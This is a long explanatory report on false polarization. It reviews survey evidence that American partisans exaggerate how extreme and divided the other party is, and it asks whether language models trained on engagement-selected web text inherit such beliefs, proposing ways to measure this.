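# Whether language models inherit exaggerated beliefs about how divided and extreme people are

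## What people get wrong about how divided they are

In an online survey the week after the November 2018 midterm elections in the United States, Democrats guessed that 52 percent of Republicans think properly controlled immigration can be good for America. The real figure was 85 percent. Republicans were just as far off, guessing that 38 percent of Democrats reject completely open borders, when 71 percent do. Yudkin, Hawkins and Dixon (2019) reported these numbers in *The Perception Gap*, written for More in Common, an organization that works against political and social division.

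Psychologists have long known about this kind of mistake. *Perceiving Political Polarization in the United States* (Westfall, Van Boven and colleagues, 2015) cites a study from the Vietnam War years in which students at the University of Oregon, both hawks and doves, placed the two camps further apart than they were.

A newer question is whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots, make the same mistake. They learn what Democrats and Republicans are like from text, and a small share of users writes most of the political posts online. A model could therefore easily represent almost everyone as angry and far from the center. That would matter to people who ask chatbots what their political opponents want, researchers who use models in place of survey respondents, and developers who want to serve users who disagree with each other. Nearly all the evidence, on both people and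 models, concerns Democrats and Republicans in the United States. It may not apply to countries with several large parties or different political divisions.

### The terms

False polarization means believing that groups are further apart, or more extreme, than they really are. A perception gap is the difference between what people think a group believes and what its members say they believe. In the immigration example, the gap is 33 percentage points. Not every perception gap is an exaggeration, because people sometimes think a group is more moderate than it is. In More in Common's survey, Independents guessed that 51 percent of Republicans consider Donald Trump a flawed person, slightly more than the 48 percent who did.

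A meta-perception is a belief about what another group thinks of one's own group, such as a Democrat's guess at how much Republicans dislike Democrats. Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of the other side, rather than disagreement over policy. Political scientists often also count warmth toward one's own side. For example, *Measuring affective polarization* (2026), a review of measurement methods, defines it as how much partisans like their own party relative to their dislike of opposing parties.

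Disagreement, dislike and misperception can each occur without the others. Two neighbors may detest each other even though they want the same tax rates, or disagree about everything while accurately understanding each other's views. Still, false polarization can lead to dislike, since a person who believes that most Democrats want open borders has a reason to fear Democrats. *The evolving study of political polarization*, another recent review, reports that social psychologists treat perceived polarization as a strong driver of hostility between groups, separate from real differences in attitude.

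### What the surveys found

The longest record comes from the American National Election Study, a nationally representative survey repeated every two years. Westfall and colleagues used more than 20,000 responses from 1970 to 2008 on ten issues, including government spending, aid to minorities and the role of women. On each issue, respondents placed themselves and then both parties on the same seven-point scale. Westfall and colleagues recoded the answers from −3 (most liberal) to +3 (most conservative) and compared the actual distance between the parties with the perceived distance. The actual distance is the average position of self-identified Republicans minus that of self-identified Democrats. The perceived distance is where respondents put the Republican party minus where they put the Democratic party.

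People typically thought the parties were about twice as far apart as they were. By the usual conventions for effect sizes, the actual differences were medium on most issues, and the perceived differences were large on every issue. Both roughly doubled over the four decades, so the ratio between them stayed about the same. The comparison is between guesses about a party and the views of its voters, so respondents may not have had voters in mind. On a few issues, people misjudged both parties in the same direction. For instance, they thought Democrats and Republicans were both more liberal on school busing than they actually were. Such an error creates a perception gap for each party without making the parties seem further apart.

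People also misjudge who supports each party. For Ahler and Sood's *The Parties in our Heads* (2017), YouGov asked 1,000 Americans in March 2015 what percentage of each party's supporters belong to certain groups. On average, respondents said that 31.7 percent of Democrats are gay, lesbian or bisexual, compared with 6.3 percent in reality, and that 39.3 percent belong to a union, compared with 10.5 percent. They also thought 38.2 percent of Republicans earn over $250,000 a year, compared with 2.2 percent in reality.

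Ahler and Sood measured the error for each group as

(estimated share − true share) ÷ true share,

and the average over eight groups came to 342 percent. That number needs some care. The item about high earners has such a small true share that it alone comes out at over 1,600 percent; without it, the average of the other seven is about 157 percent. For evangelicals and Southerners, two groups that make up about a third of Republicans each, the guesses were only five to seven points too high. People overestimated every group on the list, but the most quotable results come from groups that are rare.

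Ahler and Sood tested whether respondents were venting or just bad with percentages in an experiment with about 380 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. They offered some participants five cents for every answer within five points of the truth, enough to nearly triple their earnings, but the answers were just as far off. They made others fill in all the complementary groups so that the total came to 100, which improved guesses about black Democrats and evangelical Republicans but did little for the rest. They showed a last set each group's share of the whole population before asking, and the guesses got no better. Survey Center on American Life (2019) found the same pattern four years later. Democrats guessed that a third of their own party is LGBT, and Republicans guessed that 38 percent of Democrats are. Its benchmark for the true share was 14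 percent, more than double Ahler and Sood's, so the error was smaller but still large.

More in Common surveyed 2,100 adults about their opinions. Members of each party responded to seven statements chosen for that party. Members of the other party then estimated, from 0 to 100, how many had agreed.

| View | Held by | Actual share | Other party's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properly controlled immigration can be good for America | Republicans | 85% | 52% |
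| Racism still exists in America | Republicans | 79% | 51% |
| Many Muslims are good Americans | Republicans | 70% | 41% |
| Sexism still exists in America | Republicans | 66% | 47% |
| Government should do more to keep guns from bad people | Republicans | 65% | 47% |
| Donald Trump is a flawed person | Republicans | 48% | 47% |
| People are right to be concerned about climate change | Republicans | 46% | 44% |
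| Most police are *not* bad people | Democrats | 85% | 48% |
| Proud to be American, while acknowledging the country's flaws | Democrats | 82% | 54% |
| Men need protection from false accusations of sexual assault | Democrats | 74% | 45% |
| The US should *not* have completely open borders | Democrats | 71% | 38% |
| Law-abiding citizens should have the right to bear firearms | Democrats | 68% | 44% |
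| America should *not* be a socialist country | Democrats | 62% | 37% |
| The US should *not* abolish its immigration enforcement agency | Democrats | 53% | 40% |

Averaged over the items, each side thought that about 55 percent of its opponents hold extreme views, when about 30 percent do. More in Common counts a view as extreme if the other party would see it that way, so a Republican who denies that racism still exists holds an extreme view by the standards of Democrats. Many of the statements are also very mild, which makes high agreement easy, and Yudkin and colleagues accept that topic and wording affect the size of the gaps. Because the two parties guessed about different statements, the table can't be used to compare how well they guess. The errors were uneven across statements, and Democrats were almost exactly right about what Republicans think of Trump and of climate change.

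More in Common's later surveys found some wider gaps. In *What We Get Wrong About Each Other*, 93 percent of Republicans agreed that Americans have a responsibility to learn from the past, but Democrats estimated that 35 percent would. People also misjudge priorities. In 2024, the organization found that inflation was the top concern of both parties' voters, but many Americans thought that Democrats cared most about abortion and transgender policy and that Republicans cared most about immigration.

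People's beliefs about how the other party sees them, called meta-perceptions, are wrong by a similar amount. Moore-Berg, Ankori-Karlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *Exaggerated meta-perceptions predict intergroup hostility between American political partisans*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,056 people and followed a second, non-representative sample of 2,707 over time. Democrats and Republicans disliked and dehumanized each other about equally, but each side believed the other's hostility was about twice as strong as the other side reported. At least 70 percent of each party made this mistake, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Democrats and Republicans Dislike Each Other Far Less Than Most Believe*. "Dehumanized" is meant literally. In Landry and colleagues' *Metadehumanization erodes democratic norms* (2021), which set out to repeat the work around the 2020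 presidential election, participants rated the other party on a slider from 0, "least evolved," to 100.

The largest gaps concern democracy. Braley, Lenz, Adjodah and colleagues (2023), in *Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding*, asked 1,973 partisans about seven ways of subverting democratic norms, such as reducing the number of polling stations or banning the other side's rallies. MIT News' *Facing up to democratic distrust* reports that, on average, Democrats expected Republicans to be willing to take 5.0 of the seven actions, while Republicans said they would take 1.2. Republicans expected 5.2 from Democrats, who said 1.5. People may understate their own willingness to cheat, but they would have to do so by a lot to account for a gap of nearly four actions.

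Most of these errors are about equally large on both sides, but political violence may be an exception. *Democrats overestimate Republicans' support for political violence more than vice versa* reports that Democrats estimated Republican support for such violence at 29.6 percent, compared with 1.8 percent in Republicans' own answers. Republicans estimated Democratic support at 19.5 percent, compared with 3.5 percent in Democrats' own answers. That study had only 408 participants, but a second one with 906 found the same asymmetry.

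People also think their opponents are more alike than they are. Dias, Lelkes and Pearl asked participants to guess how 20 individual Democrats or Republicans would answer a question on a scale from 0 to 10, which showed both the average and the variety they expected. The Annenberg School for Communication's *New Study Reveals Democrats and Republicans Vastly Underestimate the Diversity of Each Other's Views* reports that participants underestimated the variety within both parties, including their own, by more than a factor of two, but did not significantly overestimate how extreme the average member is. A test of language models therefore has to measure the spread of the opinions a model attributes to a group as well as their average.

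### Why people exaggerate

Part of the explanation is how people remember groups. Ahler and Sood argue that people think of a party as a typical supporter, and that this mental picture is made of whatever sets the party apart. They borrow a formula from Bordalo and colleagues, in which a characteristic *c* becomes a stereotype of a group *g* when the ratio

Pr(*c* | *g*) ÷ Pr(*c* | not *g*)

is high, that is, when the characteristic is much more common inside the group than outside it. Suppose that 2 in 100 Republicans earn over $250,000 and 1 in 100 other people do. The ratio is 2, so wealth marks Republicans out, even though 98 in 100 of them are not wealthy in this sense. A trait that 60 in 100 people share in every party has a ratio of 1 and tells nobody anything, so it drops out of the picture. People who then use the picture to estimate percentages will guess too high for the distinctive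 traits and too low for the ordinary ones. Ahler and Sood found both errors. Participants thought that 42 percent of Democrats are white, when 60 percent are, and that 19 percent of Republicans earn under $50,000, when 41 percent do.

Sorting people into two groups may be enough to make us start exaggerating the differences between them. Westfall and colleagues compare this to labeling purplish colors "blue" and "red," which makes the colors look more different from each other.

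The media may be another cause, because nobody can meet a whole political party in person. Ahler and Sood found that for seven of their eight groups, the people who followed political news most closely had the most distorted picture. In More in Common's data, people who follow the news "most of the time" were almost three times as inaccurate as people who follow it "only now and then," and people who post about politics on social media were less accurate than people who do not. More in Common divides the public into seven segments, and the most accurate was the Politically Disengaged, who know the least about politics and have the least schooling. This is evidence against the idea that people guess badly because they are ignorant.

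People with a dark view of the other side may simply read more news, so this evidence doesn't prove that news coverage causes exaggerated beliefs. *Why partisans feel hated* (Lees, Cikara and Druckman, 2024) followed the same partisans through the 2020 presidential election. It tested whether people who post more about politics differ from people who post less, and whether a given person's meta-perceptions change when that person starts to post more. Across the factors studied, the two kinds of comparison gave different patterns. Most of the media evidence comes from surveys taken at one moment, which can only show differences between people.

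Another explanation is motive. In the election surveys, the more strongly people identified with a party, the further apart they placed the two parties, whatever their own positions on the issues. People with extreme views also saw more distance, perhaps because they assume that everyone else feels as strongly as they do. The same respondent saw a wider divide on issues where their own view was more extreme, so a general habit of picking the ends of the scale can't fully explain the pattern. Competition also seems to matter. *Inaccurate group meta-perceptions drive negative out-group attributions in competitive contexts* (Lees and Cikara, 2020) reports seven experiments and a survey, with 4,282 people in all. People overestimated how negatively their group's behavior would be judged by the other group when the two were rivals, but not when they were cooperating.

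Partisan motives cannot fully explain why people misjudge the parties. Democrats overstated the share of stereotypical groups in their own party by 214 percent, Republicans overstated it in theirs by 381 percent, and Independents, who have no side to protect, also got the parties wrong. This looks more like a shared misconception that partisanship makes worse. The distinction matters for language models, which have no party to defend. If motive were the main cause, there would be little reason to look for the error in them, but they could pick up a shared misconception from the text they are trained on.

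### What correction changes

If false beliefs add to hostility, correcting them should reduce it. Ahler and Sood told some partisans the real makeup of the other party, and those partisans then saw its supporters as less extreme and felt less distant from them.

Braley and colleagues think that many voters who value democracy let their own leaders damage it because they expect the other side to do so first. In an essay on their study, they call this a "subversion dilemma," after the security dilemma between states, in which a state may attack because it fears being attacked. To test the theory, they asked partisans seven questions about the other side's commitment to democracy and, after each answer, told some of them what the other side had actually said. In experiments with 2,543 and 1,848 people, those who were told became less willing to subvert democratic norms themselves and less willing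 to vote for candidates who do. Researchers also tested the method in the Strengthening Democracy Challenge, a Stanford University contest with 25 interventions and 32,059 participants, where it reduced anti-democratic attitudes more than any other intervention.

Correcting these beliefs has also worked outside the United States. Freitag, Kiemes and Wuttke (2025), in *Replication of "Why voters who value democracy participate in democratic backsliding"*, repeated the experiment in Germany, where several parties compete and it is less obvious which one is the other side. On a scale from 0 to 1, willingness to subvert democratic norms was 0.19 among people who received a correction and 0.25 among people who did not. The standardized effect (Cohen's *d* = 0.4) was 8 percent larger than in the original study. *Intergroup Meta-Respect Perceptions in a Context of Conflict* describes similar work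 on Jews and Arabs in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Large majorities of both groups opposed violence, but each greatly underestimated the other's opposition. Jewish and Arab citizens who learned the other group's actual views became more opposed to violence themselves.

However, there is serious evidence that correcting people's misperceptions of the other party has little effect on their own attitudes. *Correcting misperceptions of partisan opponents is not effective* (2024) reports a panel survey of 9,810 Americans whose guesses about the other party's support for violence and undemocratic practices often changed by 16 to 23 percentage points from one interview to the next. Their hostile feelings were much steadier. Guesses that change this much from month to month are unlikely to be what sustains the hostility, and their ordinary swings would probably outweigh the effect of a correction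 within about a month. The paper also pools 67 statistical tests from 12 earlier studies and finds only weak effects. In its own three experiments, participants updated their view of the other party but did not change their own support for undemocratic practices.

These results conflict less than they seem to. One method can outperform 24 others even if the average correction does little, and the German replication is good evidence that Braley and colleagues' result was not due to chance. The results directly conflict only on whether corrections change people's own support for undemocratic practices, which remains unsettled. Nearly all researchers find that accurate figures change what people believe about the other side, at least for a while. It is much less certain whether the change outlasts the survey or affects anything people do.

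### Putting the question to a language model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives in whatever voice fits. They then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, which produces a post-trained model, the kind people use in a chatbot. The difference matters for beliefs about groups. In *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025) argue that a base model carries a mixture of voices from millions of authors, and that the later training tends to flatten them into a single tone that is often liberal, professional and cautious.

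There are two main ways to measure a model's beliefs about a group's opinions. In estimation, a researcher asks the model what percentage of Republicans think that properly controlled immigration can be good for America, and compares the answer with the actual figure, 85 percent. In simulation, the researcher tells the model to answer as a Republican, repeats this many times, and counts how many of the simulated Republicans agree. The description of the simulated person is called a persona prompt, and it can be as short as a party label or as long as a life story. Kang and colleagues generated persona prompts in the form of interview transcripts, which average 2,500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

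When a model speaks as a Republican, rather than estimating what Republicans think, it risks answering as other people imagine Republicans would instead of as Republicans do. Kang and colleagues built their study around the difference between these two kinds of answer, and reused the surveys of Braley and of Moore-Berg to test it because the two are far apart in those surveys. Their test also shows that the right answer depends on the question. A model that speaks as a typical Democrat should misjudge what Republicans think, since typical Democrats do, but the same wrong number would be an error if the model were answering in its own voice.

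A model's "beliefs" here are patterns in its answers. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) define ideology similarly, as the positions a model regularly expresses, without implying an inner life. They asked 43 models to vote on 1,221 bills from Congress, rule on Supreme Court cases and answer questions from a large election survey, then placed the models on the same scales as real legislators, judges and voters. Most models looked moderate overall because their strongly partisan positions on particular topics canceled out.

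Work of this kind measures a model's political leaning, which is easy to confuse with its beliefs about the public. A model's leaning is the position it takes on an issue such as immigration. False polarization is an error in its beliefs about what Republicans or Democrats think about that issue. A model that sided with liberal Democrats on every question could still correctly estimate that 85 percent of Republicans see some good in controlled immigration, while a neutral model could put the figure at 52 percent. Among people, leaning and misperception are related to some extent, since strong partisans exaggerate more, but this may not hold for models. A test that finds a model to be left-leaning or balanced therefore doesn't show whether it exaggerates how far apart people are.

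## How selected text could give a model exaggerated beliefs

A language model could pick up false polarization even if every writer in its training data is honest about their own views. People with strong views write more about politics than other people do. Social media platforms then rank posts by how much reaction they are likely to get, and some builders of training datasets use votes to decide which web pages to keep. The result is engagement-selected text, meaning text that people wrote, platforms promoted or dataset builders kept because it drew clicks, votes, shares or replies. A model trained on such text would learn mostly about the Republicans who post, who tend to have stronger views than other Republicans.

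The evidence for this argument is strong where it concerns people and much thinner where it concerns models.

### Who writes about politics

Most U.S. social media users rarely or never post about political or social issues, and only 9 percent say they often do, according to Pew Research Center's *70% of U.S. social media users never or rarely post or share*.

Counts of actual posts are even more lopsided. *National Politics on Twitter* (Pew Research Center, 2019) analyzed 1.1 million tweets that 2,427 American adults posted in the year around the 2018 midterm elections. Ten percent of users wrote 97 percent of the tweets that mentioned national politics. People with strong views of Donald Trump, for or against, made up 70 percent of users and also wrote 97 percent of these tweets. On average, a person with strong views of Trump wrote about fourteen times as many political tweets as a person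 with milder views.

Strong views of Trump are not the same as extreme opinions, though, since nearly half of the general public strongly disapproved of him and another 29 percent strongly approved. Comparisons within each party are more useful. Among Republicans who called themselves conservative, 25 percent of tweets mentioned national politics, compared with 9 percent among other Republicans. For Democrats, the figures were 17 percent among liberals and 5 percent among the rest. The difference could be larger at the far ends, because these groups are broad enough that someone just to the right of center counts as conservative.

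People who dislike the other party also post more. *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) used the American National Election Study, in which respondents rate their feelings toward Democrats and Republicans from 0 to 100. On both Facebook and Twitter (now X), people with a larger difference between the two ratings posted about politics more often. Americans posted less in 2024 than in 2020, but this relationship became steeper, especially on X. Democrats led in posting on X by about 45 percentage points in 2020, and Republicans had a small lead in 2024, although slightly more of the users were still Democrats. A change like this affects how much of the text each party writes, but it doesn't by itself make either party look more extreme.

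Hostile discussions may widen the difference between people who post and people who don't. In *Disentangling participation in online political discussions with a collective field experiment*, Oswald, Schulz and Lorenz-Spreen (2025) recruited 520 Americans into six private Reddit communities and gave them 20 political issues to discuss over four weeks. Of these, 331 commented at least once. People who found the discussions toxic were more likely to write nothing, but those who did comment wrote more than other commenters. The comments were mostly civil, so these judgments of toxicity reflected people's perceptions as well as the content of the discussions.

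Robertson, del Rosario and Van Bavel (2024) review research of this kind in *Inside the funhouse mirror factory*. They argue that norms on social media tend to be more extreme than norms offline, and that people who mistake online norms for everyone's norms form false beliefs about each other, including false polarization.

Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) show how this mistake can happen in *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*. In three studies with 1,090 Americans, participants thought that 43 percent of Reddit users had posted severely toxic comments. In the platform's data, 3.1 percent had. Lee and colleagues attribute most of the harmful content they examined to between 3 and 7 percent of users. The 3.1 percent figure counts only users who posted a comment that nine in ten people would call severely toxic. If five in ten is enough, the figure rises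 to 33 percent and the error is much smaller. But confusion about the definition doesn't fully explain the overestimate, because in one study 185 people sorted sample comments accurately and all but eight of them still guessed too high.

The same participants were nearly right about how much text came from accounts that had posted toxic comments. Those accounts wrote 33 percent of everything on Reddit, and people in the first study guessed 38 percent. But they greatly overestimated how many people had such accounts. Oswald, Schulz and three co-authors warn in *The Tip of the Iceberg* that researchers who infer public opinion from social media can make a similar mistake. A language model learns from the text alone, so it could easily do the same.

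### What ranking promotes

Platforms make the skew worse for their readers. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of the Twitter feed for 806 users in February 2023. One contained the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm, which predicts what a user will react to, and the other contained the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated all the tweets without being told which feed each came from.

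Tweets chosen by the algorithm were more partisan and more hostile to the other side than those in the chronological feed, by 0.24 standard deviations each, a small effect by the usual conventions. The effect on anger was larger, at 0.75 standard deviations among political tweets. Users also said they wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological feed's. The comparison holds constant whom people follow, so the difference comes from the ranking. It does not measure how the ranking influences whom people follow.

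A larger experiment, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), found that the algorithm changes whose posts users see. In posts recorded in the summer of 2023, political activists appeared 27 percent more often in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and news organizations appeared 58 percent less often. Seven weeks on the algorithmic feed had no detectable effect on users' affective polarization, so people can read skewed text without coming to dislike the other party more. However, people can also compare what they read with the neighbors and relatives they know, while a language model has only other text to compare it with.

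It is less clear how much of this reaches a training dataset. Web crawlers, the programs that collect pages for these datasets, don't rely on anyone's feed, so they can pick up a post with no readers as easily as one with a million. Ranking therefore affects training text mainly by changing what people write, and there is some evidence that it does. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* found that the algorithm showed tweets with no likes about 88 percent less, so the people who wrote them get little encouragement to write more. In Oswald and colleagues' experiment, people whose comments got upvotes wrote more comments afterward. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* describes a possible loop in which Democrats reply to posts they object to, and the algorithm treats the replies as a sign of interest and shows them more such posts. Each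 reply adds new text, but the study did not test the loop causally.

A few accounts can also prompt a lot of writing elsewhere. The University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* traces British discussion of mass deportations on X to a few far-right accounts in November 2024. The topic later spread to well-known politicians and mainstream debate, although the researchers caution that social media data alone can't show that the accounts caused the spread.

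### What dataset builders keep

Much of the text on the web is menus, advertising and spam that developers don't want to train on, so they filter it. Some have relied partly on votes to do this since at least 2019, when Radford, Wu and colleagues introduced OpenAI's GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They trained it on WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. Each link needed at least 3 karma (upvotes minus downvotes), which they took as a sign that other users found the page "interesting, educational, or just funny."

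This rule selected pages by engagement, but the threshold was low. A Reddit post starts with a score of 1, so it needed only two more upvotes than downvotes to qualify. The rule also selected the linked pages rather than the arguments people had below the links.

For GPT-3, OpenAI extended the influence of those votes to a much larger part of the web. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes a classifier, a small program that sorts documents into two classes. The developers trained it to tell WebText, Wikipedia and books from unfiltered web pages, then gave priority to pages it scored as more like the first group. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) mentions a similar filter from 2020 that discarded about 98.7 percent of its data.

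The classifier scores pages by their wording and has no direct information about how many people share an opinion. When Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), they used only counts of short word sequences, and it still classified 91.7 percent of a test set correctly. A page could therefore get a high score for reading like a news article, whatever its politics.

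A newer filter relies on votes more directly. *DataComp-LM* (2024) trained a classifier on 200,000 examples of good text and 200,000 random web documents. Half of the good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of machine-written instructions and answers. The other half were questions from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five, where people ask for simple explanations, each paired with its highest-voted answer. *GneissWeb* (2025) reuses this classifier for another large dataset, and *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the classifier as efficient and effective on web-scale data.

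A filter based on votes may well make political text less extreme. People on Explain Like I'm Five vote for clear answers about things like how magnets work, so a classifier trained on those answers may well keep patient explanations and throw out angry threads. Other developers don't use votes. *CCNet* (2019) scores pages by how closely they resemble Wikipedia, and *Dolma* (2024) uses simple rules, such as removing paragraphs that don't end in punctuation.

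Votes could also tilt the text toward one party without exaggerating how far apart the parties are. *New research uncovers a seemingly universal preference for lower quality news* (Dolan, 2025) summarizes a study of seven platforms where users engaged more with news that matched the platform's dominant politics. Reddit's users lean Democratic, according to Törnberg, so their votes might favor pages that Democrats like, which would be a reason to expect a left-leaning model.

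### What a text predictor learns

In training, a model adjusts itself to give a higher probability to each next token in its data. Every token counts the same, whoever wrote it, so a person who writes ten times as much has ten times the influence. If nothing else in the text helps to tell writers apart, the model does best by matching how often each view appears in the text. For a view *v* within some group, that frequency is

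*t*(*v*) = *s*(*v*) × *r*(*v*) × *k*(*v*) ÷ the sum of the same product over all views.

Here *s* is the share of the group's members who hold the view, *r* is how many posts each of them writes, and *k* is the chance that a post ends up in the dataset. A survey measures *s*, but the model is trained on text in which the view's share is *t*. The two shares are equal only if *r* × *k* is the same for every view.

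A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a survey question has a scale from 1 to 7, and a group's members are spread over it as the table shows. Compared with people in the middle, people at the end of the scale post ten times as often and moderates post twice as often. For now, assume every post has the same chance of being kept.

| Position on the scale | Share of members | Posts per person | Share of posts |
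|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (the end) | 20% | 10 | 61% |
| 5 (moderate) | 50% | 2 | 30% |
| 4 (the middle) | 30% | 1 | 9% |

The average member is at 5.1, but the average post is at 6.1. In a second group that mirrors the first, the average member is at 2.9 and the average post is at 1.9. The gap between the groups is therefore 2.2 points for members but 4.2 for posts, even though nobody in the example lied or misjudged anyone. Dividing 4.2 by 2.2 gives a gap ratio of 1.9, where anything above 1 is an exaggeration.

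The gap depends heavily on the posting rates. If people at the ends posted only three times as often as everyone else, which is closer to Pew's comparisons within parties, the gap would be 3.3. Filtering also changes the gap. With the original rates, it would be 4.9 in a dataset that kept posts from the ends twice as often as other posts, and 3.5 in one that kept them half as often.

In this example, however, unequal posting doesn't make the groups look more uniform. The standard deviation within each group is about 1.0 among members and 1.1 among posts, because some moderate posts remain among the many extreme ones. Only a stronger skew would reduce the spread. If a model underestimates the variety within a party, as people do, unequal posting may not be the main reason.

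The example also leaves out what people write about their opponents. Democrats write much of the text about Republicans, and Republicans write much of the text about Democrats. More in Common found that people who post about politics are less accurate about the other party than people who don't, so the training text probably contains many sincere but false statements about what the other side wants. A model could learn those statements directly, even if each party's own posts were representative of its members' views.

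There is little direct evidence that models take on the character of text that people voted for. *ELI-Why* (2025) offers a hint from a small case study, in which model-written explanations for educated readers tended to be too simple when the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five had a very similar question. The question's popularity is only a possible cause, and the finding concerns style, which is far from showing that a model has the wrong idea of what Democrats believe.

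### Why a model might avoid the error

Besides posts, training text includes poll reports, survey tables and academic papers, some of them about false polarization. A model may have been trained on the finding that 85 percent of Republicans see some good in controlled immigration, and on Pew's finding that a tenth of users write nearly all the political tweets. In the example, if half of the relevant text described the groups accurately and half consisted of posts, the gap would be 3.2, still an exaggeration but a much smaller one.

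Accurate sources may also influence a model more than their share of the text suggests. A question that begins "What percentage of Republicans" looks like a line from a poll report, so a text predictor may well continue it with the kind of number that polls contain. This would improve accuracy most on questions that pollsters ask often. Even then, poll coverage might favor questions on which the parties disagree, because agreement is less newsworthy.

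A model can also learn who writes the text from many clues, such as the difference between a post on a partisan forum and a remark about taxes in a gardening blog. If it learned the posting rates, it could in principle undo the skew completely. Dividing the shares of posts in the table by the posts per person gives 6.1, 15 and 9, which become the original 20, 50 and 30 percent when scaled to add up to 100. But a model may not use this information when answering a question, even if it has it. The people in Lee and colleagues' study had a good idea of how much text the toxic accounts wrote, but still misjudged how many of those accounts there were.

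Finally, the training that turns a base model into an assistant could reduce an exaggeration or create a new one. If human raters reward balanced and careful answers, the model may learn to say that opinions within each party vary, and an exaggeration in the base model may shrink. But Kang and colleagues argue that this training flattens many voices into one cautious, liberal tone. If so, a model that can no longer write like an ordinary conservative might fall back on a stereotype when asked to speak as one.

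### What each side predicts

These arguments lead to different expectations for estimation, for simulation, and for base and post-trained models.

| Test | If selected text causes exaggeration | If models correct for it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation | The gap ratio is above 1, even on questions with well-known polls | Estimates are close to published polls, with larger errors on questions that pollsters rarely ask |
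| Simulation | Simulated partisans resemble frequent posters: further apart and angrier than survey respondents | Simulated partisans resemble survey respondents, especially when the persona prompt gives details of an ordinary life |
| Base and post-trained models | The exaggeration is already there in the base model and follows its training data | The base model is roughly accurate, or later training removes its errors |

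A model could easily give accurate estimates, because it draws on poll reports, but produce caricatures in simulation, because it draws on posts. That result would support the selection argument for simulation and count against it for estimation. An exaggeration that appears only after assistant training would count against the claim that a model simply inherits it from web text. Even if a base model exaggerates, that wouldn't prove that posting rates are the cause, since false descriptions of opponents could have the same effect. To separate these causes, researchers need to audit the political content of training datasets, or change the data and see whether the model's answers change.

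A persona prompt could test more directly whether a model has learned how members' views relate to how often they post. In the example, the members who post least are at 4 and 5 on the scale and average 4.6. A model that had learned this would give answers near 4.6 when told to speak as a member who rarely posts about politics. If its answers reflected only the volume of text, they would stay near 6.1.

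## How to measure exaggeration in a model

Researchers' measures of exaggeration can give conflicting results for the same model. Suppose a survey question has a scale from 1 to 7, where higher numbers are more conservative. The average Republican is at 5 and the average Democrat at 3. The parties are equally large, and the answers within each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5. The table shows how three made-up models, each with a different error, score on five measures.

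| | Party means | Standard deviation in each party | Gap ratio | γ | Cohen's d | Variation explained by party | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real answers | 5 and 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.3 | 31% | 0 |
| Parties too far apart | 5.6 and 2.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 2.1 | 53% | 0.6 |
| Parties too close | 4.4 and 3.6 | 1.5 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 7% | 0.6 |
| Members too alike | 5 and 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0 | 2.7 | 64% | 0.6 |

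### The gap between the parties

The gap ratio is the model's gap divided by the real gap, so the first model scores 3.2 ÷ 2 = 1.6. The ratio doesn't show which party the model misjudged, since means of 6.2 and 3 would give the same result. A model that placed both parties one point too far left would score 1, the same as an accurate model.

The ratio is also unreliable where the parties nearly agree. If the real means are 4.1 and 4.0 and a model's estimates are 4.4 and 4.0, the ratio is 4, although the model is off by only 0.3 points. Averaging such ratios gives the least divisive questions the most influence. If the real gaps on two questions are 2 and 0.1 and the model's are 3 and 0.5, the ratios are 1.5 and 5. They average 3.25, but the model's gaps add up to 1.67 times the real ones.

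*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a study of models as stand-ins for survey respondents, compares the share of each group that answers at the high end of the scale. It reports the ratio of the model's gap between groups to the real gap, and separately counts "spurious" splits, where the real gap is at most 10 percentage points and the model's is at least 25. This count picks up divisions that a model creates and avoids dividing by a real gap close to zero.

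### The γ model

The measure γ (gamma) comes from *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016), the source of the theory that Ahler and Sood borrowed. For two groups that are nearly identical, the extra weight that people give to distinctive traits leads to an approximate formula:

believed mean = (1 + γ) × own group's mean − γ × other group's mean.

A belief about a group's mean is accurate when γ is 0 and moves away from the other group when γ is positive. *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics* (Jeoung, Ge and colleagues, 2025) found an average γ of 0.44 for human guesses and 0.89 for OpenAI's GPT-4 on election survey questions. If the real means are 5 and 3, a γ of 0.44 puts the higher group at 1.44 × 5 − 0.44 × 3, or about 5.9, and a γ of 0.89 puts it at about 6.8.

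If the belief distorts both groups equally, the lower group moves down by as much as the higher one moves up, and the gap grows by a factor of 1 + 2γ. In the example, the gap grows from 2 to about 3.8 when γ is 0.44 and to about 5.6 when γ is 0.89. If the belief distorts only one group, the factor is 1 + γ.

Solving the formula for γ shows its main weakness:

γ = (believed mean − real mean) ÷ (own group's mean − other group's mean).

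γ divides the error by the real gap between the parties, so the same error gives a larger γ when the gap is small. An error of 0.2 points gives a γ of 0.1 if the parties are 2 points apart, 1 if they are 0.2 apart and 4 if they are 0.05 apart. If sampling error in the survey switches which party is slightly higher, the 4 becomes −4. Human γ averages 0.44 with a spread of 1.16 across questions, so the average describes few individual questions well.

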